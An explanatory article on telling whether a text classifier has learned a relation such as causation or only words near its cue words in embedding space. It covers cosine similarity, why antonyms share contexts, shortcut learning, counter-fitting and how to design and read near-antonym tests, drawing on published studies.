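# How to tell whether a text classifier has learned a relation or only words close to its cues

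## What is the difference between learning a relation and learning its cue words?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Some classifiers have to recognise a relation, which is a condition that holds between two or more things, called its arguments, in a given order. Examples are "A causes B" and "x is a kind of y". Researchers use such classifiers to collect causal claims from news articles and scientific papers. *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text* (Hagen, Deckers and colleagues, 2025) lists healthcare, finance and risk management among the fields where the resulting databases support decisions.

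A classifier meant to detect causal claims can score well by reacting only to words that are common in them, such as "caused". So can a classifier that reacts to any word used in similar contexts. Both are likely to mislabel "A does not cause B", and the second may also mislabel "A prevents B". A user who sees only the overall score will not know about either failure.

### How a classifier learns from words

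People rarely write a classifier's rules by hand. Instead, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, they usually attach the correct label to each text in a training set, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier to bring its outputs closer to those labels. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, each text becomes a list of numbers x, such as how often each word occurs. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, then adds the products and a constant b to get a score z = w · x + b. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the score into a probability, and the classifier outputs "yes" if the probability exceeds 0.5. In a classifier that detects positive reviews, "awesome" should end up with a high positive weight and "abysmal" with a very negative one.

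Larger systems, such as fine-tuned language models, have many more learned numbers. A fine-tuned language model processes a great deal of general text before it trains on the labelled examples. Developers can also skip the fine-tuning and prompt a large language model for the label, often with a few labelled examples in the prompt.

A classifier that takes word counts as input cannot use words that were missing from its training set. If "triggers" never occurs there, training leaves that word's weight at its starting value, and the word does not help the classifier when it appears later. Embeddings solve this problem. An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, by which a model represents a word or text. Models learn these vectors from the contexts in which words occur. For example, word2vec, a method from 2013, shifts each word's vector towards the vectors of words that occur near it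 and away from those of randomly chosen words, so words with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors.

The usual measure of closeness between embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with vectors that count how often a word occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer". The vector is (5, 3982, 3325) for "information", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (442, 8, 2) for "cherry". The cosine similarity of "information" and "digital" is 0.996, while that of "information" and "cherry" is 0.018.

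A word's semantic neighbourhood is the set of words whose embeddings lie close to its own, whatever their logical relation to it. Jurafsky and Martin point out that embeddings let a classifier handle a word absent from its training set, provided that it has seen words with similar meanings. But a neighbourhood often contains opposites too, because people use opposites in similar contexts.

### What the label of a relation depends on

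Suppose a classifier receives a sentence with two marked phrases, A and B, and should output "yes" if the sentence states that A brings B about and "no" otherwise. In its training set, all the "yes" sentences use "causes" or "leads to", as in "Stress causes insomnia", while the "no" sentences use verbs such as "resembles" and "includes". "Causes" and "leads to" are cue words because their presence in a training sentence predicts its label.

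The correct label, however, depends on which things the sentence connects, their order, and whether the sentence asserts the connection. "Stress causes insomnia" and "Insomnia causes stress" contain the same words but make different claims. Both claims are plausible, so general knowledge about sleep is not enough to determine which one a given sentence makes. "Stress does not cause insomnia" contains the cue and both arguments but asserts no causal link.

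A sentence can also be causal without containing a cue. *The Causal News Corpus* (2022) is a collection of news sentences that people labelled causal or non-causal. Its guidelines list typical connectives such as "because", "in order to" and "if", but according to Hagen and colleagues, the corpus also contains causal sentences with no signal word. In those sentences, a reader has to work out the causal link from the events.

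Anyone testing such a classifier has to define the relation first, because people define causation differently. Hagen and colleagues treat "A prevents B" as causal because A causes the absence of B, and their annotators labelled such sentences accordingly. *The Causal News Corpus* also counts conditional sentences as causal, even though the first event has not yet happened. The stress example uses a narrower definition in which A must bring about B itself, so "Stress prevents insomnia" is labelled "no". Under Hagen and colleagues' definition, the correct label would be "yes".

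### Three hypotheses about what the classifier has learned

If the stress classifier does well on its training set, at least three decision rules could explain this. Two of them are shortcuts, meaning rules that work on the training distribution but are not the intended rule.

In **lexical memorisation**, the classifier has learned that a particular word in a particular position predicts the label. The standard example comes from classifiers of word pairs. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) describes a training set in which (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal) are all correct instances of "x is a kind of y". An algorithm can learn from these pairs that "animal" in second place means "yes", whatever the first word is. In the stress example, the equivalent is a rule that outputs "yes" whenever "causes" or "leads to" connects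 the marked phrases.

In **neighbourhood learning**, the classifier learns that a region of embedding space predicts the label, so unseen words from that region also trigger the label. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) proposed this to explain why, with a large enough training set, the performance of word-pair classifiers did not fall dramatically on a lexical split, where no word occurs in both the training set and the test set. Classifiers that had only memorised words should do badly on such a split. The paper's example is "device", which occurred in one training set, and "appliance", which occurred in the matching test set and has a similar vector.

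Suppose the classifier is a logistic regression with weights w, and its input is the embedding of the sentence's verb. Replacing "causes", with embedding v, with an unseen verb, with embedding v′, changes the score by w · (v′ − v). The size of this change is at most |w| |v′ − v|. For vectors of length 1, |v′ − v|² equals 2(1 − cos(v, v′)), so two verbs with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are only about 0.45 apart, compared with 1.41 for two vectors at right angles. Unless the weights are large in the direction that separates the two verbs, the new verb gets nearly the same score as "causes", even if it isn't a synonym. Fine-tuned language models give a word a different vector in each context, but the same reasoning applies to whatever vector their final layer receives.

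If a classifier has learned the relation, its labels depend on the arguments, their order and whether the sentence asserts the link between them, even when the verb was not in the training set.

The hypotheses predict different labels for five kinds of test sentence. In the table's sentences, A is "stress" and B is "insomnia". "Cause" and "causes" count as one word, and the classifier outputs "no" unless something in the sentence indicates "yes". The table also assumes that "prevents" is near "causes" in the embedding space, which a tester can check by computing their cosine similarity.

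| Test sentence | Lexical memorisation | Neighbourhood learning | The relation (correct label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen synonym: "Stress triggers insomnia" | no | yes | yes |
| Near-antonym: "Stress prevents insomnia" | no | yes | no |
| Denial: "Stress does not cause insomnia" | yes | yes | no |
| Exchanged arguments: "Insomnia causes stress" | yes | yes | no |
| Unrelated verb: "Stress outlasts insomnia" | no | no | no |

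No single row is enough. A classifier that has only memorised its cues will correctly reject "prevents" because the word wasn't in its training data, but it will also wrongly reject "triggers". Accepting "triggers" is also weak evidence by itself, because a classifier that has learned only words close to its cues would accept it. The informative result is that a classifier both accepts unseen synonyms and rejects near-antonyms, though this doesn't show how it handles denials or swapped arguments.

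Real classifiers also mix these rules. One might react to the neighbourhood of "causes" and separately to the word "not", which would give the right label for "does not cause" and quite possibly the wrong one for "It is a myth that stress causes insomnia". So "the classifier has learned the relation" is best read as describing its behaviour, meaning that its labels match the last column of the table across many verbs, arguments and phrasings. Learning in this sense comes in degrees, so a classifier that accepts nearly all unseen synonyms, rejects most near-antonyms and fails on exchanged arguments has learned part of the relation. This leaves open whether the classifier understands causation in any richer sense.

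### Why ordinary test accuracy leaves the question open

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of texts it labels correctly in a test set held out from training. They usually get this set by splitting one collection of texts at random, so the cue words go with the same labels in both parts.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the consequence with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions no longer matched the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the positions. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller)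 would solve the original test, and more pictures from the same source, however many, would not show which rule the network had learned.

The accuracy of two rules can differ by at most the share of test items they label differently. Suppose a test set has 1,000 sentences, half of them correctly labelled "yes", and only ten contain a near-antonym, a denial or exchanged arguments. A classifier that has learned the relation perfectly gets all 1,000 right, while one that has learned only words close to "causes" can still get 990 right. Ordinary errors and disputed labels can easily hide that difference of one percentage point.

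Other summary scores do not help much. Jurafsky and Martin warn against using accuracy when one label is rare. If only 100 of a million tweets concern pie, a program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate. They recommend precision, the share of "yes" labels that are correct, and recall, the share of true "yes" cases that the classifier finds. In the imagined test, the neighbourhood classifier has a recall of 100% and a precision of 98%. The problem is which sentences the test contains, and it also occurs in real datasets of causal claims. Hagen and colleagues found that earlier datasets had almost entirely neglected denials, and that models trained without them tend to label "A does not cause B" as a causal claim.

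A test needs examples whose correct label differs from the one the cue usually accompanies. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, formalizes this idea. A shortcut becomes available when the task T and the irrelevant cue Z share information in training, I(T; Z) > 0, so that knowing the cue helps to guess the task. An ordinary test keeps the combinations of T and Z that occurred in training, while a crossed test pairs each cue with a task it did not accompany in training. In the stress example, "Stress does not cause insomnia" is a crossed item because the cue is present but the correct label is "no".

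Crossed tests can reveal a reliance on cues that ordinary tests hide. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) took texts labelled with one of four emotions and put a sentence of the form "I wrote this review in ..." in front of each. Texts labelled "excitement" always got the name of a country, neutral texts always got a city, and the two emotions in between got a mixture. They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on these texts. It was 91.5% accurate on a test set that followed the same pattern, but only 33.7% accurate when the pattern was reversed. None of the place names in the test sets had occurred in training, so the classifier cannot have relied on memorised names. It had extended the cue to new countries and cities, which is what neighbourhood learning would produce, although the experiment did not measure distances between the names.

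Prompted models can pick up a cue without any training. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave language models four labelled reviews in a prompt and added the word "movie" to the end of those with one of the labels. The largest model they tried, with 13 billion parameters, was 96% accurate on one set of film reviews, but its accuracy dropped by about 21 points when "movie" appeared at the end of reviews with the other label. Those models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Dependence on cues is still a research problem, however, as the robot study from October 2026 shows.

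A fall in accuracy on a new test set can come partly from a change in the mix of labels. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They built new test pairs by changing a single word in sentences from the training set. One model fell from 84.7% on the ordinary test to 51.9% on the new one, where people scored an estimated 94.1%. But contradictions made up 7,164 of the 8,193 new pairs, against about a third of the ordinary test. The model got 97.5% of the synonym pairs right and, by the paper's figures, roughly 46% of everything else. If the two groups had been the same size, it would have scored about 72%, which is still a real drop but a smaller one than the overall score suggests. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*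 (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake news, makes a similar correction by separating the part of a collapse caused by a changed mix of labels from the part caused by a reduced ability to tell the classes apart.

Errors are also harder to interpret when a classifier has only two labels, because it can be wrong in only one way for a given sentence. A robot that fails at its instructed task may carry out the task that the cue suggests, or it may just drop the object, and *When Listening Becomes Easier* counts these outcomes separately. If a yes-or-no classifier labels "Stress prevents insomnia" as "yes", the error could come from the neighbourhood of "causes" or from a general tendency to output "yes" for any unfamiliar verb. The row with the unrelated verb "outlasts" helps distinguish these explanations, because the error on "prevents" is evidence for the first explanation only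 if the classifier rejects "outlasts".

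## Why do words with opposite meanings lie close together in embedding space?

Embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris set out in 1954. *Distributional Semantics* (Boleda, 2026) summarises it as the claim that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. "Cat" and "dog" both fit the gap in "I just took my __ to the vet". Programs that learn embeddings apply the hypothesis in reverse. They have only texts, so they give similar vectors to words with similar contexts, and people then take close vectors as a sign of similar meaning.

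The reverse step can fail because words can share contexts for reasons other than similar meaning. Harris was aware of this. In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) describe his example of "oculist", which shares nearly all its contexts with "eye-doctor" and some with "lawyer". They also cite his remark that people can say "bumped into a pole" after a minor accident or a chance meeting with an East European.

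### Why opposites share contexts

Opposites usually share most of their meaning. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, 2013) cites the linguist Alan Cruse's observation that opposites share many properties and differ noticeably along one dimension. Giants and dwarfs both eat, walk and think, and differ mainly in height. Most sentences about either depend on the shared properties. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which differ only in the last word. "Causes" and "prevents" also appear in similar sentences, because both connect a substance, event or habit to an outcome, and both are common in medical writing. A method such as word2vec pulls both verbs towards the same neighbouring words, without accounting for the opposite claims they make.

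The contexts of opposites overlap only partly. Mohammad and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which people saw sentences with an adjective removed. Most people did not confuse the missing word with its opposite, so the rest of the sentence gave some information about which word belonged.

Opposites also tend to occur together, as in "hot and cold water". Mohammad and colleagues used the British National Corpus to compare 1,358 contrasting word pairs with equal numbers of synonym pairs and random pairs. They measured pointwise mutual information, which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. The average within a five-word window was 1.47 for contrasting pairs, 0.41 for synonyms and 0.03 for random pairs.

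In *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) tested whether this pattern is specific to antonyms. They searched 17.7 million sentences of American English for word pairs whose relation is recorded in WordNet, a lexical database. For each pair, they counted the sentences containing both words, only the first, only the second, and neither. They compared each observed count O with the count E expected if the words occurred independently, using the score G² = 2 Σ O log(O/E). A higher score means stronger evidence that the two words appear together more often than chance would predict.

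| Measure | Antonyms | Synonyms | Unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs: average G² | 915 | 164 | 7 |
| Verbs: pairs with significant co-occurrence | 91% | 72% | 24% |
| Verbs: average distance in words | 18 | 25 | 50 |
| Adjectives: average G² | 2,309 | 120 | 9 |
| Adjectives: pairs with significant co-occurrence | 97% | 76% | 36% |
| Adjectives: average distance in words | 14 | 17 | 25 |

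Antonyms also tended slightly to appear in a fixed order, with the more frequent word first. The verb figures come from only 74 antonym pairs, but the ranking was the same for nouns and adverbs.

Words that often occur together do not necessarily occur in similar contexts. For example, "coffee" and "mug" often appear together but rarely replace each other. Still, two antonyms that stand side by side have nearly the same words around them, which should bring their vectors closer. The size of this effect depends on how many surrounding words the embedding method uses, since the average distances in the table are longer than a five-word window.

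### Why similarity scores do not separate synonyms from antonyms

If antonyms share contexts, a measure of shared contexts should rate them as similar. Mohammad and colleagues calculated such a measure for their three sets of pairs, and it averaged 0.064 for opposites, 0.056 for synonyms and 0.036 for random pairs. The gap between opposites and synonyms is only about an eighth of a standard deviation. The measure can distinguish related words from random ones, but it is almost no help in determining whether a related pair agrees or conflicts in meaning.

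Learned embeddings also place words with opposite meanings close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that in GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "pricey" and "costly" but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive". The nearest neighbour of "east" is "west". Newer embeddings still have this overlap. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) compared antonym and synonym pairs in word2vec, GloVe, BERT and two OpenAI embedding models, and found that the two groups had similar distributions of cosine similarity.

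In practice, words with opposite meanings do not have opposite vectors, which would have a cosine similarity near −1. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) examined the input embeddings of many language models and found that, in almost all of them, most pairs of words or word pieces had a positive cosine similarity. Values near −1 seem to be unheard of.

### Pushing antonyms apart

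Since texts alone do not separate the two relations well, several methods add a list of known synonyms and antonyms. Counter-fitting, which Mrkšić and colleagues introduced in 2016, adjusts finished word vectors so as to reduce a sum of three penalties. With the distance d(u, v) = 1 − cos(u, v), they are:

- **Antonyms:** max(0, 1 − d(u, v)) for each listed antonym pair. The penalty disappears once the two vectors are at right angles.
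- **Synonyms:** d(u, v) for each listed synonym pair, which pulls the two words together.
- **Preservation:** a penalty whenever a word moves further away from its original neighbours, so that the vectors keep what they had learned from texts.

Mrkšić and colleagues applied this to GloVe vectors with 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs. "Cheaper" and "inexpensive" dropped out of the nearest neighbours of "expensive". On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity alone, the rank correlation between the vectors and the ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. WordNet antonyms alone raised it to 0.52. The gain was smaller in a program that tracks what users of a restaurant service want. Its score rose from 72.5 with a dictionary built from the original vectors to 73.4 with one built from the adjusted vectors.

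*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues, 2017) introduced Attract-Repel, a successor to counter-fitting that adjusts word vectors relative to other words. It pulls two synonyms together only if another word in the same batch is too close to one of them by comparison, and it pushes two antonyms apart only if another word in the batch is too far from one of them by comparison. It outperformed counter-fitting on similarity ratings.

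Both methods depend on the lists. Mohammad and colleagues found that WordNet lacked more than 90% of the contrasting pairs in a set of vocabulary questions from a US graduate admissions test. Counter-fitting also affects some pairs outside its lists. It corrected eight of 17 large errors in another set of vectors, and five of those eight pairs were on neither list. But a developer who wants "causes" and "averts" to be far apart cannot assume that the adjustment has affected them.

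### How a classifier inherits the closeness

Some programs give two words the same label because they lie close together. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes methods that start from a few words with known positive or negative scores and spread those scores to nearby words. With these methods, a word can wrongly receive the score of its antonym.

The distance between two words affects a trained classifier less directly. As in the stress example, a linear classifier with weights w gives two words with embeddings u and v scores that differ by at most |w| |u − v|, and they differ by that much only when w is parallel to u − v. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are about 0.63 apart, so their scores differ by at most about 0.63 |w|.

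A classifier therefore needs larger weights to separate close words. Suppose a logistic regression should give "causes" a probability of 95% and "prevents" a probability of 5%. Their scores must then be about 2.94 and −2.94, a difference of 5.89. If the two verbs' vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, they are about 0.63 apart, so the weight vector w needs a length of at least 5.89 / 0.63 ≈ 9.3. For two words at right angles, 4.2 would be enough. Many training methods penalise the squared length of w to discourage extreme weights, and this penalty is five times as large for the close pair.

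The direction of w usually matters more than its length. Take three made-up embeddings in which the first number stands for what "causes" and "prevents" have in common and the second for how they differ:

- "causes": (0.95, 0.32, 0)
- "prevents": (0.95, −0.32, 0)
- "resembles": (0, 0, 1)

The vectors for "causes" and "prevents" have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the training set contains only "causes", labelled "yes", and "resembles", labelled "no", a logistic regression that starts with all weights at zero moves w in the direction (0.95, 0.32, −1). When "causes" has reached a score of 2.94, a 95% probability of "yes", "prevents" has a score of 0.8 × 2.94 ≈ 2.35, or 91%. No training example penalizes the high score for "prevents", so training doesn't correct it, and the classifier confuses the two words by default.

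A classifier can still learn to separate opposites that lie close together. If we add "prevents" to the training set with the label "no", the classifier has to use the second number. The weights (0, 9.3, −2.9) with b = 0 give "causes" about 95% and the other two verbs about 5%. The vector w now has a large component along the difference between the two opposites. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, enough for many such directions, but a classifier learns to use them only if doing so improves its fit to the training data.

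In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, Kim (2014) trained a small neural network to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. In the word2vec vectors used as input, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good". The network was still 86.8% accurate with these vectors held fixed. A classifier trained on sentiment labels is rewarded for telling "good" from "bad", but one trained on causal sentences without any "prevents" gets no comparable reward.

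### Can a classifier find the difference between opposites?

For some pairs of opposites, the difference between their vectors contains usable information. *Semantic projection* (2018) tested whether word embeddings reflect how people rate things on scales such as size. It placed each item on the line from words like "small" to words like "large" and compared the positions with the ratings. Over 52 combinations of a category and a scale, the median correlation was 0.47. It fell to 0.18 with only the words for the "more" end of the scale, and to 0 with only those for the "less" end. Position between the two ends therefore matched the ratings much better than closeness to either end alone.

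Language models also have directions that separate opposites. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) finds a direction for each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, by averaging the vector differences within ten antonym pairs. The positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7. The method assumes that related antonym pairs, such as good–bad and great–awful, differ in similar directions. If "causes" and "prevents" differ in roughly the same direction as "triggers" and "averts", a classifier that has learned to separate the first pair will tend to separate the second. A tester can check whether the directions are similar by comparing the two difference vectors.

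No single direction in embedding space seems to mark antonymy in general. Luisto subtracted the embeddings of the two words in each antonym or synonym pair and trained classifiers to tell from the difference whether the pair was antonyms or synonyms. When no word occurred in both training and test pairs, a linear classifier was right about half the time, no better than guessing. A small neural network was right between 64% and 85% of the time, depending on the embedding model. The difference vectors therefore contain information about the relation, but in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

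The linear classifier fails partly because antonymy is symmetric. "Hot–cold" and "cold–hot" are both antonym pairs, but swapping the words reverses the sign of the difference vector. If the order within pairs is arbitrary, any linear score that is high for one order is low for the other, so a logistic regression can do no better than ignore the difference. The result therefore doesn't show that a linear classifier would fail to separate "causes" from "prevents", which requires only one direction with a fixed sign.

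Luisto's main observation was that UMAP, which flattens high-dimensional data into a picture, arranged the difference vectors in a swirl when the data also included randomly re-paired words. Without those words, the shape was noisier and more diffuse for most of the models. Clustering the points in these pictures gave accuracies of up to 97%. However, the method processes all test pairs at once, so a classifier that receives one sentence at a time could not use it in this form.

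### What changes with context and fine-tuning

A modern language model starts with a fixed embedding for each word, and later layers combine it with information from the rest of the sentence. This could help to separate opposites, but similarity scores for whole sentences often remain high. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym or an antonym and measured the angle between the old and new sentence embeddings. In Llama 3, the average angle was 12 degrees for synonyms and 17 degrees for antonyms, or cosine similarities of about 0.98 and 0.96. Paraphrasing the sentence, which should preserve its meaning, turned the embedding by 27 degrees. In all seven models tested, antonyms had a larger effect than synonyms, and paraphrases had a larger effect than antonyms, evidently because paraphrases change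 more words.

A model can still distinguish two words whose vectors have high cosine similarity. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) studied words with several senses in three models. The vectors for different senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer in the late layers, where the models' predictions for those senses differed most. That study did not cover antonyms, but *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) also found that cosine similarity is a poor guide to which relations a model encodes.

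In a deep network, the bound on score differences still holds for the vectors that enter a linear final layer, but it is looser for the input embeddings. For those, the limit becomes L |u − v|, where L is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a distance. Since L can be very large, two words that start close together can end up with very different scores. A tester who wants to apply the bound should therefore measure cosine similarity between the vectors that enter the final layer.

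Fine-tuning can change the embeddings. When Kim let training adjust one copy of the word vectors, the four nearest neighbours of "bad" in that copy became "terrible", "horrible", "lousy" and "stupid", and "good" dropped out of the first four. Moving "good" and "bad" apart helped the network predict the labels. In a network like Kim's, though, training only adjusts the vectors of words that occur in the training set, so the vector of "prevents" would not change if the word were absent. Fine-tuning a whole language model also changes the layers that process every word. Training on "causes" can then shift the final vector of "prevents" as well, and one cannot tell from the embeddings before fine-tuning whether the two words will end up closer together or further apart.

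## How does a near-antonym test work, and what does each result mean?

Fine-tuning can move "causes" and "prevents" closer together or further apart, so a tester has to check how the trained classifier labels sentences with "prevents". A near-antonym is a word opposed in meaning to a cue word but close to it in embedding space. In a near-antonym test, the tester collects synonyms and near-antonyms of a cue word, along with unrelated verbs, all absent from the training set. The tester then puts them into the same sentences and compares how often the classifier outputs "yes" for each group. The synonyms and near-antonyms should be equally close to the cue, so that closeness alone cannot explain a difference in their "yes" rates.

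### Finding the cue words

A tester can find the cue words in a small training set by reading it. For a larger one, it helps to count how often each word or phrase appears with each label. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, did this for pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second follows from the first. The method favours phrases that appear with one label more than 80% of the time, such as "is outdoors". An older score ranked common but uninformative phrases, such as "there is", highly.

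A word can predict the label in the data without having any influence on the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a program that checks both:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that are significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
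3. The program looks at texts that contain a pattern but have a different correct label. It keeps the pattern if the classifier outputs the associated label unusually often on these texts.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of some texts without changing their correct label, and a second model checks the edits. The program then measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

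Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and to RoBERTa, a similar model from 2019, after training both on MNLI. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, each labeled as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. Ten patterns passed the statistical filter. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", even though the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high with this pattern as without it.

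UNMASK can suggest cue words, but it cannot replace the near-antonym test. Its edits preserve the correct label, so it might change "Stress causes insomnia" to "Stress brings on insomnia". A classifier that has learned the relation outputs "yes" for both sentences, and so does one that has learned only words close to "causes". The program's results on film reviews are ambiguous for the same reason. It tested 13 patterns built on words that predicted a positive or negative label, and editing them out had no significant effect on BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express what the label records. But a classifier that reacts to words close to "terrible" would also be unaffected if an edit replaced "terrible" with "awful". Ravuru and Srivastava also note that the program misses shortcuts based on meaning or topic, which nobody can write as a simple true-or-false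 pattern.

### Choosing the verbs and the sentences

For the cue "causes", the synonyms could include "triggers", "produces" and "induces", and the near-antonyms "prevents", "averts" and "inhibits". The two groups should match in three respects:

- **Cosine similarity to the cue.** If the synonyms were closer, a classifier that had learned only the neighbourhood would accept them more often and could look as if it had learned the relation.
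- **Frequency in general text.** A model has seen rare words in fewer contexts, so it may represent them less well.
- **Part of speech and grammar.** Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, found that models coped worse with replaced verbs than with replaced adjectives, so a test should not compare verbs in one group with adjectives in the other.

The tester should measure cosine similarity in the model before fine-tuning, because distances in the trained classifier's final layer partly reflect what it has learned. If the classifier perfectly separated verbs like "causes" from verbs like "prevents", that layer might have no near-antonyms close enough to the cue to test. Final-layer distances are still useful afterwards for explaining the result.

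"Unseen" means that neither the word nor related forms, such as "prevented" and "prevention", appear in the labelled training set. The general text used to pretrain a language model will have contained all these words, but without the classifier's labels.

The unrelated verbs, such as "outlasts" or "outweighs", control for a general tendency to output "yes". *Pun Unintended* (2025) shows why this control matters. It replaced the pun word in sentences such as "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" and asked language models whether the result was still a pun. All the models tended to call the altered sentences puns, but they made somewhat more errors when the replacement resembled the pun word in meaning or sound than when it was a random word.

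Each verb then goes into the same set of sentence frames, sentences with a gap for the verb, such as "Stress ___ insomnia", so the nouns cannot cause a difference between the groups. The nouns should make both claims believable, because a language model may otherwise respond to whether the claim is true instead of what the sentence states. One option is to use invented names for substances and illnesses.

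Some verbs don't fit some sentence frames. Zgreabăn and colleagues kept a replacement only if a language model rated it at least as probable in the sentence as the original word, which left 10–30% of the candidates. Glockner and colleagues dropped sentences in which the new word formed a rare two-word sequence, such as "Michael Syria" when "Syria" replaced "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan".

Finally, people should check the labels. Glockner and colleagues had three workers answer simple questions about each pair of sentences, such as whether both described the same event, and used the majority's label. Errors are common when nobody checks. Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian (2022), in *BioNLI*, had language models write false conclusions for biomedical abstracts, and two experts judged that only 86% of a sample of 50 were unsupported. If 14% of the near-antonym sentences in a test should have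 been labelled "yes", a perfect classifier would appear to wrongly accept 14% of them.

### Reading the acceptance rates

The table gives five possible results for a classifier that should label only "A brings B about" as "yes". All the figures are invented.

| Synonyms accepted | Near-antonyms accepted | Unrelated verbs accepted | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 81% | 6% | Neighbourhood learning |
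| 94% | 5% | 5% | The classifier has learned which verbs express the relation |
| 8% | 6% | 5% | Lexical memorisation |
| 94% | 92% | 90% | A tendency to output "yes" for unfamiliar verbs |
| 94% | 45% | 6% | Partial learning, or a mixture of rules |

In the neighbourhood result, the rate for near-antonyms is (81 − 6) / (94 − 6) ≈ 85% of the way from the rate for unrelated verbs to the rate for synonyms. In the second result, this figure is 0%. The 13-point gap between synonyms and near-antonyms in the neighbourhood result suggests that the classifier is somewhat sensitive to meaning, but not enough to be useful. If the three groups are the same size, its overall accuracy is 69%, compared with 95% for the classifier in the second result.

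A middling acceptance rate for near-antonyms, such as 45%, can have different causes. The classifier might accept "inhibits" in every frame and reject "prevents" in every frame. Or it might give all near-antonyms a probability of around 50%, so that small differences between frames decide the label. The tester can distinguish these cases by checking the rate for each verb. The tester can also compare the probabilities of a synonym and a near-antonym in the same frame. If the synonym scores higher in nearly every frame, the classifier can distinguish the two, and the tester may only need to move the threshold for "yes".

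Prompted models can favour one answer when a text looks odd, which distorts raw scores. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) gave GPT-4o (2024) MNLI sentence pairs with the nouns removed. The share of pairs that received its most frequent answer rose from 38% to 65%. The model kept only 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after correcting for this bias. Odd sentences could have the same effect in a near-antonym test, so the unrelated verbs should sound about as natural in the frames as the near-antonyms do.

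### The 2018 test by Glockner and colleagues

Glockner and colleagues made their one-word changes to sentences from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs similar to MNLI. For example, they paired "The man is holding a saxophone" with a sentence where he holds an electric guitar. Replacing a word with a synonym makes the correct label "entailment", while replacing it with an antonym or another incompatible word makes it "contradiction". All the replacement words occurred in the training set, though many of the combinations were new to the models. For antonyms taken from WordNet, they required the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original word and its antonym to exceed a threshold.

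They tested several models trained on SNLI. Decomposable Attention matches up the words of the two sentences and compares them using fixed GloVe embeddings. ESIM also uses word order and adjusts its embeddings during training. KIM is ESIM with the WordNet relations between words as additional input. The table gives their accuracy on the ordinary test, on all 8,193 new pairs and on some of the categories.

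| Test pairs | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | KIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI test | 84.7% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| All 8,193 new pairs | 51.9% | 65.6% | 83.5% |
| 894 synonym pairs | 97.5% | 99.7% | 92.1% |
| 1,147 antonym pairs from language-learning websites | 41.6% | 70.4% | 86.5% |
| 706 antonym pairs from WordNet | 55.1% | 74.6% | 78.8% |
| 699 pairs of colours | 85.0% | 96.1% | 98.3% |
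| 663 pairs of ordinals, such as "fifth" and "16th" | 2.1% | 21.0% | 56.6% |

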